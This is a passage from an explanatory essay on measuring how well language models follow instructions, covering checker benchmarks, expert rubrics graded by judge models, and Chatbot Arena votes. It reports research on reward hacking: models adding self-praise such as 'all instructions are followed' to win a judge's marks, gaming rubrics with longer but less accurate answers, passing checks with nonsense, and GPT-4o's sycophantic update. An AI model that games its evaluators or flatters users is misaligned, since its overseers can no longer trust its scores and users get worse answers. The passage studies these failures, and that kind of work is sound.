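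Ai2's results follow a similar pattern, with AlpacaEval scores rising by one point after light training and falling by 12 after heavy training. There are too few measurements to fit a curve, and the light training also included mathematics. The cause also differs. A reward model is a flawed estimate of what people like, and more data can improve it. A comma counter already counts commas perfectly, and more data won't enable it to detect a missing explanation.

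Gao and colleagues also found that penalizing a model for moving away from the original had much the same effect as stopping training early. Yoon and colleagues found the same when training with checkers. On the smaller Qwen3 model, a penalty strong enough to preserve answer quality left the IFBench score at 23.0, against 22.2 before training. Without a better reward, the developer could avoid the loss of quality mostly by giving up the gain in the score.

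### Larger models

Larger models can show the same trade-off. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports results for a 32-billion-parameter Ai2 model that reasons before answering, at three points during reinforcement learning.

| Olmo 3 Think 32B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 80.6 | 34.4 | 78.6 |
| After 750 steps | 89.0 | 47.6 | 74.2 |
| After 2,300 steps | 93.8 | 68.1 | 69.1 |

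The rules may not have caused the whole decline. Only about 30,000 of the 105,000 training prompts involved them. Most of the rest were mathematics and programming problems, which could also have changed how the model writes. Another 21,000 were general chat prompts, for which a judge model rewarded good answers, yet the AlpacaEval score still fell. The longer training also raised the score on a 2025 mathematics competition from 72.5 to 78.1.

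The seven-billion-parameter version went through similar training without a decline. Its IFEval score rose from 75.9 to 88.2. Its AlpacaEval score rose from 50.6 to 52.1, which is not much larger than the usual variation between runs. So the harm isn't inevitable, and it doesn't simply shrink or grow with model size. But when Yoon and colleagues compared three Olmo 3 models before and after reinforcement learning on IFBench prompts, all three followed more rules afterwards and their answers received lower ratings.

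The strongest of their own five settings, the larger Qwen3 model with reasoning, also did comparatively well, accounting for six of the 14 improvements on the benchmarks where the judge saw the whole prompt. Reasoning may help a model find an answer that satisfies both the rule and the user, though a single setting is weak evidence.

Among leading commercial and open models, Yoon and colleagues found that those with higher IFBench scores tended to give worse answers to the same prompts. Three judge models gave one explanation by DeepSeek V4 Pro an average rating of 9.3 out of 10. When the researchers required exactly five numbers in the answer, the model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which passed the check, but its average rating fell to 2.0. Outsiders can't tell how much of this comes from training on checks. The judges again didn't see the rules, but the poor answer can't be blamed on the rule,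 because a normal explanation could easily include five numbers.

### Rewards for answering the request as well

Developers can train a model on rules without an obvious loss in its other abilities if they also reward it for answering the request. In *IFDECORATOR*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025) rewarded an answer only if it passed its checks and a judge model decided that it did what the user wanted. This is stricter than Ai2's remedy, because an answer that dodges the request earns nothing. The IFEval score of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model rose from 79.5 to 87.4, while its average over 12 tests of general ability stayed at 75.3. Its score on a benchmark of conversation quality rose slightly.

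Guo and colleagues also wrote trap prompts to catch shortcuts. One asks for a blog post title in double angle brackets, "like <<title>>", and a model falls into the trap if it returns the word "title". The judge's decision cut the rate of such shortcuts from 14.5% to 7.6%. The team kept the traps out of the training reward because a model could otherwise learn to avoid those traps and still take other shortcuts.

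Running a judge model takes computing time, which Yoon and colleagues avoid with a method called CALIF. It uses the original model to estimate how likely an answer would be as a reply to the request without its rules. For example, "Config" is a very unlikely reply to a request for an explanation. Before training, the original model answers each request once with the rules and once without them, and the likelihoods of the two answers set a range. A passing answer within the range earns a bonus, one below it earns only the checker's reward, and one above it earns nothing. Averaged over the five settings, the models passed 35% of IFBench prompts, up from 27%, and their answers were as good as before. This gain in pass rate was less than half the gain from training on the checks alone.

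The upper limit turned out to be necessary. When the researchers rewarded more likely answers without it, one model learned to repeat itself, because repetition is easy to predict. Its answers became more than three times as long, and their average rating fell from 4.0 to 1.9, lower than after training on the checks alone.

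## Replacing the checker with a rubric and a judge model

Ai2's bonus for well-rated answers and CALIF both keep the checker and add something to it. Surge AI would rather replace the checker with a judge model that marks each answer against an expert's rubric. AdvancedIF, which Meta released in November 2025, works this way. Nonsense should no longer get full marks, but the score is still a proxy whose quality depends on what the experts leave out of the rubric and how often the judge is wrong.

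### How Meta and Surge AI built AdvancedIF

AdvancedIF consists of 1,645 dialogues in three categories, for which He and colleagues give these averages:

| Where the instructions are | Dialogues | Turns per dialogue | Criteria per dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a single message | 402 | 1.00 | 7.44 |
| Spread over earlier messages | 736 | 7.69 | 6.08 |
| In a system prompt | 507 | 11.21 | 9.81 |

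A *system prompt* is a set of instructions that a company gives its chatbot before any customer writes to it. Instructions can also be spread over several messages. In an example from Surge AI, a user is planning a weekend in Florida. Over four messages, the user adds a massage, moves a museum visit, corrects the time of a dinner reservation and finally insists on being back at the hotel by 8 pm. Downtown is 40 minutes from the hotel, so a good plan has the user leave downtown by 7:20. None of IFEval's 25 checkers could test whether a plan does this.

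Each dialogue went through the same steps:

1. An expert wrote a request. For the longer dialogues, the expert first talked with a chatbot and then wrote a final message that fitted the conversation.
2. The chatbot answered. Meta kept the prompt only if this answer broke at least one instruction.
3. The same expert wrote a rubric of up to 20 yes-or-no criteria for the final answer, and other people reviewed it in several rounds.
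4. To test a model, OpenAI's o3-mini reads the dialogue, the model's answer and the rubric, and marks every criterion as met or not met.

If *v*ᵢ is 1 when the judge marks criterion *i* as met and 0 otherwise, an answer to a prompt with *d* criteria scores

> *v*₁ × *v*₂ × … × *v*_d,

which is 1 if the answer meets every criterion and 0 if it misses any. A model's score in a category is the percentage of its answers that score 1, and its overall score is the average of the three categories.

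Meta deliberately avoided prompts that also test other abilities, such as factual accuracy. That makes sense for isolating one skill, but Surge AI presents the benchmark as a test of whether models "satisfy what humans actually want", and people generally want accurate answers.

Since Meta kept only prompts that had made a chatbot fail, a score of 75 doesn't mean that a model fails a quarter of ordinary requests. The selection also disadvantages some models more than others. He et al. don't name the chatbot their experts used. If it was one of Meta's Llama models, the prompts are especially difficult for Llama models, and Llama scores look worse than they should next to competitors' scores.

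### Seven criteria for a list of hikes

He et al. print the full rubric for one request. The user had a list of hikes in the Ozarks and wanted two of them replaced.

| Criterion | Could a script check it? |
|---|---|
| Five to eight hikes in the Ozarks | The number, but not the location without a list of trails |
| Each trail's name in a bold, italic and underlined header | Yes |
| One to three brief paragraphs describing the hike under each header | The number, but not whether they describe the hike |
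| Hikes in order of average time, shortest first | Yes, going by the times in the answer |
| The time at the end of each section | Yes |
| Times in the form "Xhrs Xmins" | Yes |
| The two unwanted trails replaced with different ones | Yes, by comparing the old and new headers |

A script could decide five of the seven criteria and the countable part of the other two. This is one of 1,645 rubrics, and others cover tone or staying in character, which no short program can judge. It still shows that experts who were free to write any criteria often wrote ones a program could check.

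For a request like this, the main advantage of a judge model is that it saves work. Each IFEval checker works for every prompt with its type of instruction, but the request about hikes needs its own program. A rubric of seven sentences is quicker to write than seven functions, although a language model could now draft the functions too.

The paper also shows how an expert marked one answer. The answer met six criteria and failed on the headers, which were bold but not italic or underlined. Under AdvancedIF's scoring, that answer gets zero for a mistake that a script would have caught.

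Gibberish about birds would no longer pass, but no criterion requires the trails to exist or the times to be right. The expert's note on the first criterion gives the number of hikes, eight, but not their locations. An answer with eight invented trails and invented times in ascending order could therefore pass six criteria, and all seven if the judge doesn't know the Ozarks. It would beat the answer with the missing italics, even though that answer would be much more useful to a hiker.

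### Why the scores are lower than on IFEval

In the 2025 results, GPT-5 led with 77.9, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro with 74.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro with 68.4 and Claude 4 Sonnet with 63.8. In June, LLM Stats (2026), a website that collects benchmark results, listed a higher score of 85.0 for Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1. Its list had only one other model, so developers don't seem to report AdvancedIF scores often.

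Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 51.4 on AdvancedIF and 89.9 on IFEval. This looks like strong evidence that IFEval flatters models, but most of the gap could come from the number of instructions per prompt. On AdvancedIF's single-message prompts, the model scored 60.7. If it had the same independent chance *p* of meeting each criterion, then

> *p*^7.44 = 0.607, so *p* ≈ 0.935.

IFEval prompts have only 1.54 instructions on average. A model that follows each instruction with probability 0.935 would pass about 90% of the prompts (0.935^1.54), almost exactly Llama 4 Maverick's score.

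The calculation is rough, since failures aren't independent and Meta selected its prompts for difficulty. But it means the drop from 89.9 to 51.4 isn't evidence that the experts' instructions are individually harder to follow than Google's. By the same calculation, GPT-5, which scored 86.9 on the single-message prompts, met about 98% of the criteria.

Yoon and colleagues avoid this confusion by reporting both the share of answers that meet every criterion and the share of all criteria met. The all-or-nothing score works well for some requests, such as a meal plan for a family with a dairy allergy, where one mistake can ruin the answer. It works less well when the mistake is missing italics, but AdvancedIF treats both mistakes the same way.

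A single total can also hide changes in the scores that make it up. When Zhou and Shbita had models turn written descriptions into diagrams, a revised prompt raised one small Llama model's logic score from 67.71 to 80.58, while its combined score fell. A developer who looked only at the total would have rejected the revised prompt, even if logic mattered most.

### How reliable the judge is

He and colleagues compared their judges with human experts using a measure called F1. Suppose the aim is to catch broken criteria. *Precision* is then the share of the judge's objections that the experts agree with, and *recall* is the share of the experts' objections that the judge also raised. F1 combines them:

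> F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 is 1 if the judge and the experts agree completely, and low if either precision or recall is low. For example, if the experts find 22 broken criteria and the judge also flags 22, but only 16 are the same, precision and recall are both 16/22 and F1 is 0.727.

| Judge | F1 against experts |
|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick, untrained | 0.515 |
| After learning from experts' markings | 0.656 |
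| After reinforcement learning as well | 0.728 |
| o3-mini, without special training | 0.723 |

Surge AI's claim that the trained judge is 41% better than ordinary prompting holds for the untrained Llama model, but o3-mini with ordinary prompting did about as well as the trained judge.

The figures are hard to interpret because He and colleagues don't say which label the figures are for. If the experts consider 80% of the criteria met, a judge that marks every criterion as met would score 0.89 on the "met" label without reading the answers. The published figures make more sense if they measure how well the judge detects unmet criteria, or if they average the scores for the two labels.

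All-or-nothing scoring makes the judge's mistakes matter more. If the judge wrongly fails each met criterion independently with probability *e*, a perfect answer to a prompt with *n* criteria passes with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ.

| Number of criteria | 1% error | 2% error | 5% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.08 (earlier messages) | 94% | 88% | 73% |
| 7.44 (single message) | 93% | 86% | 68% |
| 9.81 (system prompt) | 91% | 82% | 60% |
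| 20 (the maximum) | 82% | 67% | 36% |

With a 5% error rate per criterion, nearly a third of perfect answers to the single-message prompts would fail. Longer rubrics would fail even more of them. *LIFT* describes a newer benchmark, ComplexConstraints, with 10 to 40 criteria per prompt. At 40 criteria, only 13% of perfect answers would pass.

The real rate at which o3-mini wrongly fails criteria is probably below 5%. GPT-5 passed 86.9% of the single-message prompts. Even if all of GPT-5's answers were perfect, o3-mini would have wrongly failed only about 2% of the criteria, assuming o3-mini's errors were independent.

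Judges seem more likely to make the opposite mistake and accept criteria that an answer hasn't met. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared five judge models with the majority verdict of three stronger ones on medical and scientific questions. All five wrongly accepted more criteria than they wrongly rejected. On the medical questions, GPT-5 wrongly accepted 4.4% of all criteria and wrongly rejected 3.0%. GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper model, wrongly accepted 10.3% and wrongly rejected 6.8%, and a small Qwen3 model wrongly accepted 37.1%. On AdvancedIF, an answer that breaks a single rule gets full credit if the judge misses the violation.

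*IF-RewardBench* (2026) tested 22 judge models on ranking answers by how well they follow instructions. The best, Gemini 3 Pro, had a Kendall correlation of 0.609 with the correct ranking, meaning it ordered about 80% of pairs correctly. People reached 0.755, or about 88% of pairs. Leading open models scored around 0.4 or lower, and no dedicated reward model scored above 0.2.

Judge models did better when they graded each constraint separately than when they compared whole answers, which supports using rubrics. But they did worse on constraints of style and situation than on objective ones, and worse on good answers than on poor ones, so they are least reliable for the qualities that scripts can't check and for the strongest models.

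Zhou and Shbita found that scores on ComplexBench varied when the same judge marked the same answers again, and that they shifted by 2% to 4% between the English and Chinese versions of the prompts. They recommend using programs to check anything a program can decide and asking the judge narrow questions about the rest. For diagrams, software would check the syntax and the judge would assess only meaning and logic.

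### Training a model on rubrics

Meta also used rubrics to train Llama 4 Maverick. Experts couldn't write a rubric for every training prompt, so He and colleagues trained another copy of the model on several thousand expert rubrics and had it write the rest. The copy's criteria matched those of experts with an F1 score of 0.790, up from 0.639 before training. The trained judge then marked the model's answers. An answer earned a reward of 1 if it met every criterion and 0 otherwise.

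Surge AI's essay says Meta used "the human-written rubrics as reward signals", but according to the paper, people wrote the training prompts and a model wrote the rubrics. The difference matters to a customer deciding how many expert rubrics to buy, because several thousand were enough to train a model that wrote more.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| AdvancedIF | 51.4 | 58.1 |
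| MultiChallenge, a test of long conversations | 37.4 | 40.3 |
| IFEval | 89.9 | 90.0 |

The model improved in all three of AdvancedIF's categories, with the largest gain on system prompts, from 42.4 to 51.5. The training prompts came from the same supplier as the test prompts, which probably helped. MultiChallenge came from other researchers, so its gain of 2.9 points is better evidence that the model learned something general. The change on IFEval is too small to support a conclusion. Rewarding the model for the share of criteria it met, instead of only for meeting all of them, gave a lower AdvancedIF score of 53.6. He and colleagues suggest that this reward gave a weaker incentive to meet every criterion and was affected more by the judge's errors.

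Surge AI concludes that training on what people asked for "works better" than training on counts of capital letters. The paper doesn't test this, because it doesn't compare the model with a version trained on checkers. It also includes no human ratings of the trained model's answers and no measure of their accuracy or general quality. Training on checkers also looked successful until researchers measured those things. Outsiders can't easily run the missing tests because, as *LIFT* points out, Meta has not released the rubric writer, the trained judge or the training code.

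Early in the experiments, the model learned to get higher marks from the judge by adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers. In one example, a teacher wanted five jokes about numbers for a kindergarten class. The model followed almost every joke with a note on which of the teacher's instructions the joke met, then revised one joke and printed the whole set again. To stop this, He and colleagues added two criteria to every rubric, one against odd additions such as long self-evaluations and one against answers that break off in mid-sentence. They write that this fully solved the problem, but their evidence is a comparison of sample answers, without any counts.

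Another pair of samples shows the effect of a weaker judge. The user requested a party invitation in the voice of a friendly dragon, with only five exclamation points. The model trained with the untrained judge wrote an invitation, commented on its own exclamation points, and rewrote the invitation again and again. The model trained with the better judge wrote it once and stopped. He and colleagues rightly present this as the better result, but the invitation contains ten exclamation points, and its first paragraph has 34 words when the user wanted about 50. A few lines of code would have caught both errors, which is a good argument for the mixed approach that Zhou and Shbita recommend.

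### HealthBench and the length of answers

Rubrics can cover factual accuracy if their writers include it, as they did in HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of medical conversations. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, HealthBench has 5,000 realistic scenarios from 26 specialties and 49 languages. Its roughly 48,000 criteria cover accuracy, completeness, communication, awareness of context and instruction-following. GPT-4.1 grades the answers, and it agreed with doctors about as closely as the doctors agreed with one another.

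HealthBench assigns each criterion positive or negative points instead of using all-or-nothing scoring (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025). An answer can therefore lose points for dangerous advice and still get credit for the rest. A single marking error affects the score less than in AdvancedIF, but the scoring also encourages longer answers, because each extra sentence is another chance to meet a criterion.

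OpenAI acknowledged this problem in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) and began to adjust scores for length. For HealthBench, the formula is

> adjusted score = raw score − 2.99 × (*L* − 2,000) / 500,

where *L* is the average length of the model's answers in characters. Shorter answers gain points and longer ones lose them. OpenAI estimated the size of the adjustment by running its models at different levels of wordiness.

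The adjustment can change which model looks better. GPT-5.1 Instant had a raw score of 50.8 and GPT-5.3 Instant had 47.9, so the newer model seemed to have got worse at medicine. But its answers averaged 1,724 characters, compared with 2,208 for the older model. After the adjustment, both scored 49.6, because the gap between their raw scores was about what OpenAI would expect from length alone.

On HealthBench Professional, a version for clinicians' questions, only the best systems score well above doctors. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports scores of 43.7 for physicians' answers, 43.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36.1 for Grok 4.20. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on its own and 59.0 inside OpenAI's product for clinicians. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, reports a length-adjusted score of 63.4 for the company's new model.

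The highest scores are good evidence that the best models cover what physicians consider important in an answer, but weaker evidence that they give better advice than a doctor. A doctor may leave out an unlikely diagnosis after judging that the reader doesn't need it, and the answer then scores lower on a rubric that gives points for mentioning it. A length adjustment reduces the advantage of long answers, but it doesn't distinguish sensible omissions from careless ones.

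### Models that learn to satisfy the judge

Developers also train models with medical and scientific rubrics, and several research teams have studied the problems that result. Mahmoud and colleagues work at Scale AI, a competitor of Surge AI, so their criticism of rubrics doesn't obviously help their employer. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small Alibaba model, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI) to grade its answers. A panel of three leading models from different companies then graded the same answers against the same rubrics.

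Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones, so by the end most of the apparent progress was false. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't grow.

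HealthBench, which was not used in training, showed the same pattern. Under the weak judge, the model's score peaked after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while under the strong judge it was still rising at the end of training.

The researchers sorted 53,447 of these wrongly accepted criteria by cause. In 36%, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In about 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer only implied. In the rest, it accepted a related idea in place of the right one. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong judge, but in nearly the same proportions. Experts can prevent some of these mistakes by splitting compound criteria, such as the first hiking criterion, which combines a number with a location.

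The damage can be severe if training continues long enough. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They tracked the model's progress on different questions using Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much. On a difficult part of HealthBench, Claude's score for the model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising to 72%. On scientific questions, Claude's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. Gao and colleagues found the same rise and fall with reward models.

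Yang and colleagues blame general criteria such as "well-organized", which recur in many rubrics. A model that starts every answer with a neat bulleted summary can meet such a criterion every time, whatever the summary contains. They therefore leave out a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step, so that no shortcut is always rewarded. On the scientific questions, this raised the average score late in training from 50.4% to 57.4%.

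The remedy reduced the decline but didn't prevent it, and it hardly changed the peak. A developer who stopped the ordinary training at its best point, around step 200, would have had a better model than one who used the remedy for 600 steps. But to know when to stop, the developer needs a signal other than the training judge's score.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a measure that takes little compute. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compared how likely it was to write those same answers with and without the rubric. The closer the two probabilities, the more the model has learned what the rubric describes. During training, this measure correlated with the panel's scores at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of their peak.

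A judge's preferences also affect which shortcuts a model finds. Real judges have many biases at once, so *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) introduces one bias at a time. The researchers added a bonus to the ordinary score whenever an answer contained a chosen feature, such as particular words, a fixed format or self-praise. A small Qwen3 model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight experiments.

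In training on instruction-following, the model began to exploit the favoured words at about step 116, the format at step 301 and self-praise at step 478. It exploited a feature sooner if the feature was already more common in good answers, because training for good answers then makes the feature more common too, and the model encounters the bonus earlier. Self-praise did the most harm, lowering the model's IFBench score from 31.7 to 23.7, whereas the same training without a planted bias raised it to 33.3. The researchers chose the size of the bonus, so the experiments show how a model comes to exploit a judge's weakness, but not how common such weaknesses are. Meta's experience suggests that a preference for self-praise, at least, can arise without anyone planting it.

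### Rewarding what an answer contains

Better judges solve only part of the problem, because a judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward a worse answer. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this by having the three panel models compare answers from the medical model they had trained under the strong judge with answers from the original model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the prompts when it could see the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it could not.

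The panel's ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, suggest why:

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The trained model's answers were longer and made more factual claims, including more false ones. The judges in this comparison were language models, and people might be more patient with a long answer to a medical question, but the loss of factual correctness is hard to dismiss as a difference in taste.

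Mahmoud and colleagues attributed the problem to what the rubrics reward. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, 90.2% of the weight was on those that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and 8.6% was on those that require the judge to verify a claim or that forbid something. During training, the share of the first group that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its results on the second group fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. This is a correlation, and the researchers didn't test whether a different balance of criteria would have produced better answers.

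An automated system generated these rubrics. HealthBench's physicians did better, putting 22.5% of the weight on errors and things to avoid, but they still put about three quarters on things to include. The hiking rubric also lists only things the answer should contain, apart from requiring the removal of two trails.

The imbalance arises because faults are harder to anticipate than required facts. A doctor can list the six facts that a good answer about chest pain should contain, but can't list every false or distracting thing a model might add. Meta's researchers added a criterion against self-praise only after seeing a model praise itself.

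## Asking people to compare whole answers

A person who reads a whole answer can object to a fault that nobody thought to put in a rubric. Anyone who asks what some code does and gets only the word "config" will see that something is wrong. Human comparison uses this ability by showing a person two anonymous answers to the same request and asking which is better. But people also pick answers for reasons that have little to do with usefulness, and developers can train models to exploit those reasons.

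### From votes to ratings

The best-known example is Chatbot Arena. A visitor types any request, reads answers from two models and clicks one of four buttons: left is better, right is better, tie, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that the site uses comparisons because it is hard to get many different people to apply one grading scale consistently.

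A plain win rate would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. The site therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each competitor a single rating. If *R*_A and *R*_B are the ratings of models A and B on the scale that chess players use, then

> P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400)).

A computer chooses the ratings that make the actual votes most probable. For example, Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) gives GPT-5 Chat a rating of 1112.6 and Llama 4 Maverick a rating of 1000 on a similar leaderboard. The difference is 112.6, so GPT-5 Chat should win with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.2815)), or about 66%. The top two models on a leaderboard can be almost evenly matched. Claude Opus 4.1, in second place, has a rating of 1093.6, so GPT-5 Chat should beat it only 53% of the time.

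The predictions depend only on the differences between ratings, so adding 100 points to every model would change none of them. This means the ratings can't show whether any of the models is good enough to use. The "both are bad" button gives some information about that, but voters' standards for choosing it change over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examines 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of models that had not changed. In fourteen pairs that voters judged often in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, yet the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend in 2024. People had become harder to please without changing their minds about which model was better, which is a good argument for asking them to compare answers instead of marking each one out of ten.

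### Do the leading laboratories rely on it?

Surge AI writes that researchers at leading laboratories leave academic benchmarks to the marketing department and use human evaluations as their "gold standard". Surge AI sells human evaluations, so the laboratories' own statements are better evidence of how they evaluate models.

Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* describes blind comparisons on 1,276 tasks, in which Surge AI's professional raters preferred the new model to Claude Sonnet 4.6. The company calls human preference "a direct signal" of whether better benchmark scores lead to a better experience. On another page, Microsoft describes blind comparisons between the same two models as showing "parity". Both descriptions could fit a narrow win. If each task received one vote and there were no ties, chance could move the result by almost three percentage points either way.

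OpenAI uses human judgement as one check among several. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), before a release the company runs automated tests, which it treats as "a proxy for how useful our model is", as well as safety tests, hands-on sessions with in-house experts and a trial with a small number of users. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in a podcast interview quoted by Willison (2025) that his company's "north star" was the value people report getting from its products and what they choose to use. That is also human judgement, but from customers rather than hired experts. He was also wary of benchmarks that are easy to game, citing the Arena as an example.

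The laboratories take human judgement seriously, but "gold standard" is too strong a term for it. Evidence from public voting contradicts Surge AI's stronger claim that blind comparison gives "a read on the experience itself, not a proxy for it".

### Length, formatting and tone

On Scale AI's leaderboard, an answer 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won only 20%. Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people may take the wait as a sign of deeper thought.

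LMSYS, the research organisation that then ran Chatbot Arena, introduced a correction for such effects in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). It adds style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

> P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*β*_A − *β*_B + *γz*)),

where the *β*s are the models' strengths, *z* is the difference in style and *γ* is the weight that voters give to it. For length, *z* starts as the difference between the two answers divided by their sum. An answer of 40 tokens against one of 20 therefore counts as a large difference (0.33), and 520 against 500 as a tiny one (0.02). LMSYS then rescales the features so that their weights are comparable. The weight for length was 0.249, about eight times the weight for bulleted or numbered lists and more than ten times the weight for headings or bold text.

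After the correction, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. But the formula can't distinguish an answer that is long because it explains its reasoning from one that is padded. LMSYS acknowledges this and proposed randomised trials to measure the effect of length properly.

Tone also matters. Arena, the company that now runs the site, found that very enthusiastic answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. When it corrected for tone and emojis as well as formatting, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the rankings, and the drier Claude 3.7 rose.

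A preference for friendly, well-laid-out answers is harmless if the answers are equally good, but it becomes a problem when style outweighs accuracy. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or ungrammatical.

### Llama 4 and private testing

Goodhart's law applies to human votes as well as to comma counts, because developers can tune a model to win votes. In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on the leaderboard, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Meta released the official version, users noticed that it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the model they had voted for, as Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports. The leaderboard's operators said, in a statement quoted by Willison, that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental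 version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Zuckerberg later said it had been "relatively easy" for his team to tune a version that could be near the top.

Later that month, in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) accused the leaderboard of letting a few large companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, and ten from Google between January and March. They disclose that several of them work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

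Publishing the best of several scores exaggerates quality even if the versions are identical, because some will score higher by chance. To show this, the researchers entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

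Arena replied that the scores of the identical copies were within the expected margin of error. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, since a developer who publishes only the best score is taking advantage of that margin. The more important disagreement is about how much the developer gains. Singh and colleagues ran a simulation but describe it inconsistently. In one place they say ten versions add about 100 points, and in another they say 20 versions add about 50. Arena objects that these numbers depend on a spread of scores the researchers chose. It puts the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says that even this fades as new votes come in.

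A rough calculation supports the lower figure. Each of the two copies' ratings was uncertain by about 20 points either way. If a developer entered 27 identical copies with that much uncertainty, the luckiest copy would gain about 20 points on average. A model with a 20-point lead wins 53% of votes. Users would hardly notice that difference, but it is enough to overtake several models when many have similar ratings.

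Besides luck, private testing selects for what voters like. Arena argues that any larger gain "has to come from substantial model improvements", which assumes that whatever wins votes is an improvement. If a developer tries 27 versions that really differ, the winner will be the one that voters like most, perhaps because it is longer and more cheerful. Fresh votes will then confirm the result, because the new voters will probably like the same things.

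The researchers also objected that the data is shared unevenly. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, together received less than a third. In an experiment, they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, and its win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena points out that a model judges Arena-Hard, so the experiment doesn't show how human voters would respond. That objection is fair, but the more worrying result is that the gain was so narrow, which suggests that the model got better at the leaderboard's kind of question without improving in general.

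Arena says every developer may test as many versions as Arena's system can handle. It also promised that if more than ten versions were tested privately in parallel, it would mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

### The update that flattered people

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025 had more serious consequences than a distorted leaderboard. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week at the time.

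In its account of what went wrong, OpenAI says it had added a training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This and several other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The company thinks the thumbs data probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. It didn't publish an experiment that isolates this cause, so the case is weaker evidence than Ai2's training runs with checkers.

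Before the release, the automated test results looked good, although none of the tests used to approve releases measured flattery. Users in the small trial seemed to like the new version, but some in-house experts said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users and released it, a decision it later called wrong.

A thumbs-up rates a single answer, but pairwise comparison wouldn't necessarily have helped, since OpenAI's trials also collect side-by-side preferences. Someone who asks whether to quit a job and start a business may well prefer the answer that calls the plan brilliant, and find out a year later that the other answer was better. OpenAI said in its first post about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It has since committed to blocking a release based on expert doubts, even when user trials look good.

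The experts did only slightly better than the users. According to OpenAI, they were worried about a change in tone and style, but none explicitly reported flattery.

### Casual voters and people who check

Chiang and colleagues tested the quality of Arena votes by having graduate students at Berkeley judge a sample of the same comparisons. Each comparison was between GPT-4 Turbo and another model. The students didn't know which model had written which answer, and they checked facts with a search engine, taking three to five minutes per comparison.

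| Raters | Opponent | Agreement | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters and an expert | Llama 2 13B | 73–78% | 73–75% |
| Two experts | Llama 2 13B | 90% | 79% |
| Voters and an expert | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 74–83% | 67–71% |
| Two experts | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 79% | 76% |

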